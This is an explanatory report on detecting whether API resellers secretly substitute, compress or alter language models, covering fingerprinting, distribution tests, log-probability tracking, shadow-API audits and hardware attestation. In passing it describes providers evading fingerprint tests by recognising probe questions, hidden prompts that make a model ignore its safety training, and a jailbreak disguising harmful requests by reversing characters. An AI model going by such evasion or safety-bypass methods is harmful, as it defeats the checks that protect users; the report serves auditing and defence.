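Suppose Hamper's maker suspects that Gridway has stopped serving Heron 3. It cannot inspect Gridway's machines, but it can send Gridway questions and compare the answers with a *reference*, a set of answers that certainly come from Heron 3. If Heron Labs has published the model, Hamper's maker can run its own copy to get the reference. Otherwise it can buy answers from Heron Labs directly.

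A single pair of answers proves little, because a language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random and rarely answers the same way twice. The tester therefore has to compare distributions. Let *R*(*a* | *q*) be the probability that the reference gives answer *a* to question *q*, and let *S*(*a* | *q*) be the same probability for the service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the problem as a choice between two hypotheses:

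H₀: *R*(*a* | *q*) = *S*(*a* | *q*) for the questions tested

H₁: the two distributions differ

A *false positive* occurs when a test rejects H₀ even though H₀ is true. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of this. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Power depends on how large the difference is and how many answers the tester collects.

### Finding the nearest known model

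Sometimes a tester has no particular model in mind and wants to know which one a service runs. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built a three-step fingerprinting tool for this purpose. They designed it for security testers, who can look for a model's known weaknesses once they have identified it.

1. The tester sends eight chosen questions. Some ask about the model itself, such as "Who created you?". Others make a harmful request, to see how the model words its refusal, or mix several languages.
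2. A small neural network converts the questions and answers into a signature, which is a list of 384 numbers. Its developers trained it to give one model similar signatures under different hidden instructions and random settings.
3. The software compares this signature, *u*, with the stored signature *v* of each known model, using the cosine similarity *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|). The model with the highest similarity is the result.

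A model's false answers about its identity can help identify it. Phi-3-mini wrongly called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium gave the right family name, so this error helps distinguish the two.

Pasquini and colleagues tested 42 models. The version of the tool that chose from a fixed list was right 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. The version that chose the nearest stored signature was right 91% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 81.2% for models that had a stored signature but weren't used to train the network, which is usually the case for new models.

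The tool picks the model with the closest stored signature, so it would misidentify any model whose signature isn't stored. The researchers added a separate check for unknown models, which was right about 82% of the time. The tool also confused Llama-3-70B-Instruct with Smaug, another company's fine-tuned version of that model.

LLMmap could therefore help Hamper's maker discover that Gridway had switched to an unrelated model. It would be poor at detecting a compressed copy of Heron 3, because its signatures are meant to stay the same when a model changes slightly. A provider could also try to evade LLMmap by recognizing its questions and changing the answers. When the researchers simulated a provider that altered its answers to two types of question, accuracy fell by more than half, although a tester could recover most of the loss by asking other types.

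### Comparing two sets of answers

Model Equality Testing needs a named suspect. The tester puts the same questions to the reference and the service, collects several answers to each, and measures how far apart the two sets are with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

MMD² = E *k*(*x*, *x*′) + E *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2E *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *x*′ are two answers from the reference, *y* and *y*′ are two from the service, and E means the average. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got their best results with a *k* that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If both sets come from one model, answers should be as similar across the sets as within them, so MMD² should be close to zero.

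Suppose the prompt is to describe a candle in two words. The reference's three answers are "warm light", "warm light" and "warm glow", and the service's are "soft glow", "soft glow" and "warm glow". Let *k* be the share of word positions at which two answers match, so "warm light" and "warm glow" score 1/2.

- The three pairs within the reference score 1, 1/2 and 1/2, an average of 2/3.
- The three pairs within the service also average 2/3.
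- The nine pairs across the two sets score 3 in total, an average of 1/3.

MMD² = 2/3 + 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

To check whether 2/3 is surprisingly large, the tester runs a *permutation test*. If one model wrote all six answers, the labels "reference" and "service" are arbitrary, so the tester shuffles them and recalculates MMD². Of the 20 ways to divide six answers into two labelled groups of three, 4 give an MMD² of at least 2/3. The p-value is therefore 4/20, or 20%, well above the usual 5% limit. Although the two sets look different, six answers are too few to reject H₀.

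Gao and colleagues asked 25 questions and collected an average of ten answers to each, which took about 250 calls to the service. Across several kinds of compression and watermarking, the median power was 77.4%. That figure comes from comparing tokens. Services often return only plain text, so the tester must compare characters instead, which lowers the power for subtle changes. The results below are for a service that claims to run Llama-3.1 8B.

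| What the service actually runs | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B, the previous version | 76% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% |
| Llama-3.1 8B with a statistical watermark | 32% |
| Llama-3.1 8B compressed to 4 bits | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B compressed to 8 bits | 7% |

The last figure is barely above the 5% that false positives alone would produce.

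In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers can reach a particular model) that offered Llama models, and flagged 11 because their outputs differed from the published model's. Each test cost less than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from the published model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's answers varied less than the published model's, which could result from a change in how the service samples tokens, so the test doesn't show that Perplexity ran another company's model.

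### One answer per question

Asking a service the same odd question ten times may alert a dishonest provider to the test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, proposes a method that asks each question once and uses questions from real conversations.

The tester sends 100 questions to the service and generates 100 answers to each with a local copy of the reference model. The tester then scores how unusual each answer is for the reference model. At each position in the answer, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the tester takes the logarithm of the rank of the token the answer used. The score is the average of these logarithms, so an answer that always uses the top-ranked token scores zero.

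For each question, the tester then works out where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores:

*r* = (*b* + *U* × *t*) / 100

where *b* is the number of reference scores below the service's score, *t* is the number equal to it, and *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the reference model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the service runs a different model whose answers are often unusual for the reference, the values of *r* bunch up near 1.

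The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the values are. With *n* questions and the values sorted so that *r*<sub>(1)</sub> is the smallest,

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ( (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*<sub>(*i*)</sub> )²

For four values, ω² has its minimum of 0.02 when they are evenly spread at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. It is 0.78 when they are bunched at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The tester rejects H₀ if ω² is above the level it would exceed only 5% of the time by chance if H₀ were true.

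Zhu and colleagues gave their rank-based test and the MMD test 100 calls each. Because a provider might substitute another model for only some requests, they averaged each test's power, or its chance of detecting the substitution, over every share of substituted requests from none to all. For models compressed to 4 bits, the rank-based test averaged 0.39 to 0.64 and MMD averaged 0.21 to 0.63. Both tests did badly at 8 bits, where the rank-based test averaged 0.049 for Gemma and Mistral, no better than its false positive rate. It averaged 0.86 to 0.90 when the provider had added hidden instructions to make the model ignore its safety training.

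The rank-based test was also less affected by a trivial formatting error. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of Mistral's answers, which shifted every character one place to the left. The MMD test compares answers position by position, so it flagged the service in every trial. After the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%, close to the rank-based test's 19%.

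The method requires fewer calls to the service, but it needs 10,000 reference answers and the reference model's internal probabilities. A tester can normally get those probabilities only by running a published model, so the method is of little use for checking a reseller of a closed model.

### Why text tests miss subtle substitutions

The weak results at 8 bits matter because a provider could save money by secretly serving a compressed model. One form of compression, *quantisation*, stores a model's internal numbers with fewer digits, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether quantisation can be detected from a model's text alone.

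Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from an original model and 10,000 from its 8-bit version could not reliably tell which of the two had produced new answers. Their accuracy across four model families was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. Similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. Exam scores didn't help distinguish the versions either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

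Quantisation changes each token's probability only slightly, so the model usually picks a token that the original model could easily have picked too. Random sampling already makes two answers from the original model differ so much that the extra difference from quantisation is hard to detect.

A provider can hide a larger change by substituting the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for a fraction *f* of them, customers receive a mixture of the two distributions, and the difference from the reference shrinks with the square of *f*:

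MMD²(reference, mixture) = *f*² × MMD²(reference, substitute)

At *f* = 0.2, only 4% of the original signal remains, and the tester would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it. Cai and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they replaced 20% of the genuine answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from an 8-bit version, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, which is its false positive rate. A provider saves less money by substituting only some answers, but it can still cheat on one request in five with little risk of being caught by a test of that size.

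A provider that recognises a standard test question can also send it to the genuine model and use the substitute for everything else. Zhu and colleagues make this harder by using ordinary questions, but they did not test their method against a provider that knew exactly how it worked.

### Log probabilities and numerical noise

Before choosing a token, a model assigns a probability to every candidate, and some services return the logarithms of the highest few along with the text. These *log probabilities* show how likely the rejected tokens were, so they can reveal a change too small to alter the text.

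This check is difficult in practice because the same model can give different numbers for the same input. Cai and colleagues ran identical models on two types of Nvidia chip and in two software packages, and the log probabilities differed within the first 20 tokens. They also compared commercial services with their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with random sampling turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly across 100 questions.

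Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of addition in a language model often depends on how many requests the server processes together, which changes with how busy it is. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide between them, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

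A tester must therefore tolerate some mismatch, and a substitute model that differs by less than the tolerance will pass. Cai and colleagues still consider log probabilities the strongest software method, but not accurate enough to prove whether a model has been substituted. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how a verifier can reproduce an output exactly if the provider records its hardware, its software and how many requests it processed together. However, a provider that secretly substitutes models has little reason to keep such records.

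Averaging removes some of the noise without the provider's help. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent services the single letter "x" and asked for a one-token reply. They averaged each candidate token's log probability over many requests, took the mean absolute difference between the averages from two periods, and ran a permutation test. They then made small changes to five models and measured how well several methods separated changed models from unchanged ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

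But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. The method also compares a service with its own earlier behavior. Averaging removes noise that varies between requests, but not a steady difference between two kinds of chip, so an alarm could come from a new model or just new hardware. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in a little over four months. When they asked providers about earlier alarms, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

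A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), gets similar results from text alone. It searches for inputs where a model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied. With random sampling set to its minimum, a tie produces sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The method scored 0.9 on a similar set of small changes, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, it monitored 53 endpoints and detected lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. Gridway's customers could use such a method to learn that something had changed, and then pay for a fuller test.

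### Tool choices and hidden instructions

An agent often returns an action with no text around it, such as an instruction to add an event to a calendar. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) identifies models by these actions.

The tester gives the model an ordinary task, such as scheduling a team meeting, and several tools that would do it equally well, with names like "create_event" and "schedule_meeting". Models consistently choose some of these tools more often than others, probably because of their training. The tester shuffles the tools so that a tendency to pick the first one listed can't affect the result. After 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks, the software calculates how often the model chose each tool and adds up the squared differences from the reference's rates. If the reference picks one tool 70% of the time and another 30%, while the service picks them 40% and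 60% of the time, that task contributes 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, before scaling. The total is a form of MMD² in which *k* is 1 when two answers use the same tool for the same task and 0 otherwise. The tester then uses a permutation test to check whether the total is too large to be explained by chance.

A full test takes 1,000 calls and usually costs well under a dollar. Wang and colleagues compared 36 published models, separated all 630 pairs, and never flagged a model as different from itself. Model Equality Testing did equally well. The rank-based test also separated every pair but flagged two models as different from themselves.

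The methods' results diverged once Wang and colleagues gave five small models one of three system prompts containing hidden instructions. The models themselves were unchanged, so every report of a substitution was a false positive.

| Method | A single blank space | "You are a helpful assistant." | A customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
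| Rank-based test | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 15 |
| LLMmap, adapted to compare two services | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 15 |

A politer tone changes many words but may not change which calendar tool a model picks. The text tests were strictly correct, because Gao and colleagues' hypothesis is about the distribution of answers, and a hidden instruction does change that distribution. But it is a mistake to conclude from this change that the model itself has changed.

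Fifteen trials on five models are too few to give precise rates, and all five models had under two billion parameters, far fewer than a typical commercial model. AgentProv's advantage was also smaller with instructions written for agents, which told models how to call tools. With these instructions, AgentProv produced false positives for two of six models, Model Equality Testing for four, and the rank-based test for all six.

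Hidden text also appears on real services, and the token counts they report can reveal it. Wang and colleagues found that the counts at 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints did not match the model's official format. They then ran three tests on nine endpoints. Model Equality Testing flagged eight, the rank-based test seven and AgentProv two. Nobody outside the providers knows which endpoints ran the right model, so AgentProv's lower count doesn't prove that it was more accurate.

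AgentProv's tolerance also makes it miss some substitutions. It passed a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B that both text tests flagged, although it caught a 4-bit Llama model. It also passed a service that used GPT-4o for half of its requests and the cheaper GPT-4o mini for the rest. A substitute fine-tuned to copy the reference's tool choices passed on the tasks used for training but failed on new ones, so testers should keep some tasks secret.

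### What a result allows a tester to say

A positive result shows Hamper's maker that Gridway's answers to these questions, under these settings, differed from the reference by more than chance would easily explain. It doesn't yet show that Gridway replaced Heron 3, because hidden instructions, a different sampling setting or a missing space could also have caused the difference.

How likely substitution is depends on how often honest providers fail the test. Suppose that 10% of providers run an unrelated model and that the test always catches them. If 5% of honest providers fail, the chance that a flagged provider is cheating is

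0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

If every honest provider uses hidden instructions and two-thirds of them fail the test, as in the experiment with Model Equality Testing, the chance that a provider that fails is dishonest falls to 14%. Before accusing a provider, a tester should compare token counts, repeat the test with another method and ask the provider about its settings. A match from LLMmap needs similar care, because it means only that one model in the database was a closer match than the others.

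A negative result is stronger evidence against a substitution when the test is more likely to detect it. If the test would almost certainly catch an unrelated model, a negative result is good evidence that Gridway did not use one for these requests. The same result is almost no evidence about 8-bit compression. With 7% power to detect compression and a 5% false positive rate, a negative result lowers the estimated probability of compression from 10% to 9.8%. A tester who reports "no difference found" should therefore also report which substitutions the test could have detected, and how reliably.

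Even a powerful test shows only which model the service is using while the test runs. Gridway could pass on Monday and switch models on Tuesday, and a test on either day would not establish which model misread Ines's order. Establishing that would require evidence created when the model handled the order, such as a signed statement from the hardware.

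## Services that sell one model under another's name

A *shadow API* is an unofficial service that resells access to a named model without disclosing how it obtains that access. Customers use shadow APIs because they often cost less than the developer's own service or work in countries that the developer doesn't serve. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran. In this section, the source of an output is the model that produces it, and customers usually have to rely on the seller's claim about which model that is.

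### The audit of three shadow APIs

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026, later revised) is the first systematic audit of these services, called shadow APIs. The researchers began with papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects with public code that used a language model's API, 21 contained a shadow API's address. The researchers searched GitHub for those addresses, then for any new ones they found, and identified 17 shadow APIs and 187 papers that used them. Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals with no verifiable identity, and four have since shut down.

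The researchers then audited three popular services, which they call A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They tested eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that finds the nearest known model, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a different model than the one advertised.

| Model sold | Nearest match | Service | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
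| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A and E | Small open model |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H | Small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H | Small open model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H | Same official price, but no extended reasoning |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A | Older version |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | A | Larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H | Larger model |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A and E | Newer model |

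In four of the mismatches, the substitute was a small open model, which is cheap to run. Customers might not notice such a swap. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.93% on a set of hard science questions, close to GPT-4o mini's 44.61%. The difference was clear only in competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.33% and GPT-4o mini 14.44%.

Another four matches were to larger or newer models than the ones advertised, which is odd for a fraud. Service H charged $2.18 per million output tokens for GPT-5-mini, while OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5. If H served GPT-5 and paid the list price, it lost money on every answer. Service A could have served Gemini 2.5 Flash without a loss, because it charged seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was more than Google charged for 2.5 Flash. Either some resellers get access below the list price or some of the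 matches are wrong.

The GPT-5 matches also look doubtful. GLM-4-9B is a small model that should do far worse than GPT-5 on competition mathematics, but accuracy at A and E fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. These endpoints may have run a strong model that was not in LLMmap's database.

There is better evidence that the endpoints differed from GPT-5 in some way. Model Equality Testing, which compares a service's answers with the official ones, found a difference at both services on both sets of questions. Across all models and question sets, it found differences in 19 of 22 comparisons at A, 14 of 22 at H and 7 of 22 at E.

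### The right model with the wrong answers

LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services. But the model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, was 83.82% through Google's own service and averaged 36.95% through the shadow APIs. On a test of legal reasoning, its accuracy was 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the shadow APIs.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but disabled or shortened its reasoning before it answers. That would save money and could leave the fingerprint intact. But less reasoning may not explain the whole drop, because DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length, got about 73% of the same medical questions right through its official service. The resellers may also have cut off or rewritten the prompts.

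The three services agreed with Google's own service on almost the same share of the medical questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. Three independent operators would be unlikely to happen to degrade a model by the same amount. They may have shared a supplier or a default setting, or all handled something in the researchers' requests differently from Google.

Whatever the cause, a clinic that checked only the model's identity would have accepted all three services. It would also have needed to test the model on medical questions with known answers.

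### How many alarms are true

Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints to measure how often their tests were wrong. Three served the named model, and the other three imitated mismatches from the audit, such as GLM-4-9B sold as GPT-5. LLMmap wrongly flagged a substitution in 3% of its tests on the correctly labeled endpoints and missed the substitution in 5% of its tests on the mislabeled ones. Model Equality Testing had a similar false positive rate, 4.67%, but missed 18.67% of substitutions.

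The meaning of an alarm also depends on how common substitution is. If a share *p* of endpoints substitute another model, then with LLMmap's error rates

share of alarms that are true = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*))

If 46% of endpoints substitute another model, about 96% of the test's alarms are correct, but if only 2% do, the share falls to about 39%. In a market of 1,000 endpoints at that lower rate, the test would catch 19 of the 20 dishonest ones and wrongly flag about 29 honest ones.

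The rate of model substitution among resellers could be near 2%. *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), by the company BazaarLink, tested 171 reseller endpoints over two weeks in April 2026 and found at least one sign of substitution at 10 of them (5.8%). Under a stricter rule that required repeated signs, it counted 2 of 149 (1.3%).

BazaarLink discloses in its *llm-api.net relay probe report* that it sells access to AI models itself. It could benefit if the resale market looked honest or if its rivals looked dishonest, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

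BazaarLink seems to count each reseller's web address as one endpoint, while Zhang and colleagues counted each model at each reseller separately. If Zhang and colleagues had counted resellers instead, all three would have had at least one mismatch. They chose services popular with researchers, many of whom are in countries without official access. These customers may be easier to cheat because they can't readily compare the answers with the real model's. Neither study's sample gives a rate for the whole market.

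BazaarLink probably missed some substitutions, because it made fewer than four test runs per endpoint on average and raised an alarm only when independent kinds of evidence agreed. It checked its method on only 18 substitutions and six genuine models. None of the genuine models triggered a false alarm, but six is too few to show that false alarms are rare. Still, the whole study raised only ten alarms, so false alarms can't have been common.

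LLMmap's false positive rate may be higher than 3% for real resellers, which often add their own instructions to a customer's request. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ran LLMmap on 16 endpoints that served the model they advertised, and it raised false alarms at five of them (31%). When they varied the instructions and settings on five models, LLMmap raised 19 false alarms in 30 tests.

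| Share of endpoints that substitute | True alarms if 3% of honest endpoints fail | True alarms if 31% fail |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 96% | 72% |
| 2% | 39% | 6% |

The higher error rate also changes what the audit says about its own 24 endpoints. If *A* is the share of endpoints with an alarm and *f* is the false positive rate, the estimated share that substitute is

*p* = (*A* − *f*) / (0.95 − *f*)

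Given that 45.83% of endpoints failed the test, the estimated share that swapped models is 47% if the false positive rate is 3%, but only 23% if it is 31%. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival test, and because they had only 16 endpoints, the actual false positive rate could be from about 11% to 59%. Still, their result is a good reason to treat 46% as the share of endpoints that failed a test rather than the share that cheated.

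Newer tests can have the same weakness. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, identify a model by repeatedly asking it to make simple choices, such as picking a number. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. But when they told DeepSeek Flash to answer in lower case or in a set format, their test rejected the genuine model at least 99% of the time.

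### Other audits of resellers

Fang and colleagues' own test uses questions about obscure numbers that the genuine model always answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. It raised no false alarms on the 16 honest endpoints or in the 30 tests with varied settings. On real resale platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints (25%), and six of those seven sold Claude models. On one platform, answers from the model sold as "Claude Opus 4.6" differed from the reference on 47.9% of the questions, whereas the genuine model's answers differed from its own earlier ones on 4.3%.

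Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version at five of them but the more expensive version at only one. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, and concluded that a higher price doesn't indicate quality. Their analysis covered 24 endpoints and could easily have missed a real link, so that conclusion is too strong. Fang and colleagues' evidence suggests that paying more improves a customer's chances of getting the right model but doesn't guarantee it.

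A reseller can also be reliable for one model and not for another. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial resellers with software that estimates which model wrote each answer. It attributed 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service to GPT-5, but only 13% of those from the worst reseller. Another reseller's figures were 35% for GPT-5 and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers found no disclosure of such changes in the resellers' public documents. These percentages don't show how many requests went to another model, since hidden instructions could also make genuine answers harder to recognise.

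### When the provider discloses the change

Some providers say openly that they may use a different model, but users can still be mistaken about which one answered.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page safety document. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the document revealed some requests about building advanced AI would silently go to a less capable model. Willison quotes the document's wording as "limit effectiveness", which could also cover methods other than switching models. Readers of the document knew that Anthropic might downgrade a request, but they couldn't tell whether it had downgraded theirs. A researcher comparing models could have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as showing Fable 5's full capability. After complaints, Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make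 the switch visible.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a safety check blocks a request in one of the company's apps, an Opus model answers it by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. This is a *fallback* rather than model substitution because Anthropic announces it each time.

Users can still lose track of which model is answering. The conversation stays on Opus until they switch back, so someone who overlooks the notice may think Fable 5 wrote everything that follows. The checks also cover files and search results, so a user may trigger a switch without typing anything sensitive. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new check would flag harmless coding requests more often. If a user pastes the answer into an email, the label isn't copied with it.

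Anthropic's help page says that businesses building products on the model must turn on the fallback themselves, though a commentary republished by gmagazine describes it as automatic for them too. If Hamper ran on Fable 5 and its maker turned on the fallback, the maker could find out which model had answered, but Ines would know only if Hamper showed her.

With *automatic routing*, software chooses a model for each request. The gmagazine commentary describes Cursor Router, launched in July 2026, which chooses based on a request's subject and difficulty. Cursor published the general rules but not which model handles each type of task. Customers who choose it know that the model will vary, so Cursor doesn't deceive them, but they may not know which model wrote a particular piece of code.

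Compressed models are harder to notice because they keep the same name. According to the commentary, OpenRouter warns that some of its hosts serve compressed models at lower prices, that these models' answers can differ, and that customers can't see this in their logs. Customers can restrict the compression they accept, but OpenRouter favours cheaper hosts by default. A customer who never reads the warning will reasonably assume that a model has the same quality on every host that lists it under the same name.

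Providers can also point an existing name to a new version. A dated name such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" refers to one release, while a name ending in "-latest" refers to whichever release is newest. A "-latest" name is accurate on any given day, but two people who use it a month apart may get different models.

Customers can sometimes check whether a provider uses a fallback as often as it says. Suppose Gridway announces that it sends some requests to a smaller model when it is busy. If Heron 3 picks the number 7 in 60% of trials and the smaller model does so in 20%, a mixture with a share *s* from the smaller model should pick it in

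60% − *s* × 40%

of trials. If Gridway's service picks 7 in 50% of trials, *s* is about one quarter. Miao and colleagues do this with five questions at once. In simulations with an even mixture, their estimates were typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question, and by less than 2 with 500. The method assumes that the provider sends every kind of request to the fallback equally often. It therefore suits a fallback for busy periods but not Anthropic's, because asking for a random number wouldn't trigger a safety check.

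### Papers that name a model

Researchers who report GPT-5's score in a paper may have measured a different model if they used a shadow API. Of the 187 papers that Zhang and colleagues found, 116 had passed peer review, and together the 187 had more than 5,900 citations.

The audit doesn't show that any particular paper is wrong. Finding a service's address in a project's code doesn't prove that the published results came from that service, and the services may have behaved differently when the authors used them. Zhang and colleagues have been notifying the authors but haven't published the list of papers, since most were written before anyone expected such checks. This is fair to the authors, but readers can't tell which papers need rechecking.

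The errors could go in either direction. One safety test disguised harmful requests by reversing their characters. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's service and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs, so a safety paper based on a shadow API would have made the model look safer than it was. A substitution could also change the ranking in a comparison of several models.

Repeating the affected experiments might not cost much. Zhang and colleagues estimate that redoing those in 30% of the papers would cost $115,000 to $140,000 in total. The 30% is an assumption, and the estimate leaves out later work that relied on the original results.

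For new studies, they recommend official access where possible. Researchers who can't get it should record the service's address, the exact model version, the date and the price tier, and publish the raw answers, so that others can re-examine a result if doubts arise.

However, their rules for testing a service are too strict. They advise researchers to avoid any endpoint that fails a single check, and to repeat a short version of the fingerprint test daily or every few thousand requests. If each test has a 3% false positive rate and the errors are independent, an honest endpoint tested daily has a 46% chance of failing at least once in 20 days. Another rule rejects endpoints whose response times vary by more than 15% of the average. Lin and colleagues measured variation of 35% to 67% on OpenAI's own GPT-4o service, so the genuine model could fail if researchers applied the rule to individual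 requests. Researchers should retest a failed endpoint with another method before they discard their data.

Even an endpoint that passes every test may have served another model for some of the study's requests. Unless the service can supply signed proof of which model it ran, authors should write that they requested GPT-5 through a named service on given dates, not that they tested GPT-5.

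## Proofs and marks that tie an output to a model

Output tests can't show what a service ran when nobody was testing it. A provider can create better evidence while the model is answering, either with protected hardware that signs a statement about its software or with a mathematical proof about the answer. A developer can also put a mark in the output itself, and the mark may remain after someone copies the output. In this section, "source" means the model that produced an output or, where a method can't identify the model, the company behind it.

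### How attestation works

*Attestation* is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. It depends on a *hash*, a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and there is no practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Text tests rarely detect an 8-bit copy of Heron 3, but its hash would differ from the original's.

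Cai and colleagues describe how to build an attested service. If Gridway used their design for Heron 3, it would work as follows.

1. Gridway starts a virtual machine whose memory the processor protects, so that Gridway's own staff can't read or change it. A protected graphics chip, which does most of the model's arithmetic, joins through a secure channel.
2. As the machine starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system and its settings. A program in that core then checks the rest of the disk.
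3. The server software hashes Heron 3's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and compares the result with the expected hash.
4. The software generates a key pair. The processor signs a report that contains its measurements and identifies the public key.
5. Hamper's maker checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurements with published values. It also checks that its own connection uses the public key in the report.

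Without the last check, Gridway could show a genuine report from one machine and send its customers' requests to another. The check covers only one connection. Ines's phone connects to Hamper, not Gridway, so she has to trust Hamper's maker to perform the check. The report also doesn't show which answers the machine produced, so evidence about the candle order would require the software to sign each answer with its private key.

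*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working service of this kind. Its developers put the expected hashes inside the measured software. At startup, a loader checks the weights, settings and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) against these hashes and doesn't load the model if they differ. Users rely on the server to check the graphics chip's own attestation.

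Cai and colleagues measured the cost with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip.

| | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9.23% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16.18% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | −15.38% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | −2.88% |

The 2.88% loss matters most for a busy provider's prices, because it sells tokens by the million. Customers wouldn't notice an extra 11 milliseconds. The test didn't cover large models that run across several chips, where the overhead could be higher.

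### What attestation leaves to trust

Customers have to trust the chip maker's master keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Physical attacks are a particular problem because the provider being checked usually has the machine in its own building or rents it from a company that does. Nvidia excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the H100's guarantee, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review by the consultancy noze. In 2025, university researchers attached a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered keys that let them forge attestation reports. Attestation is therefore strong evidence when a provider would only change its software, but weaker when it is willing to tamper with its hardware.

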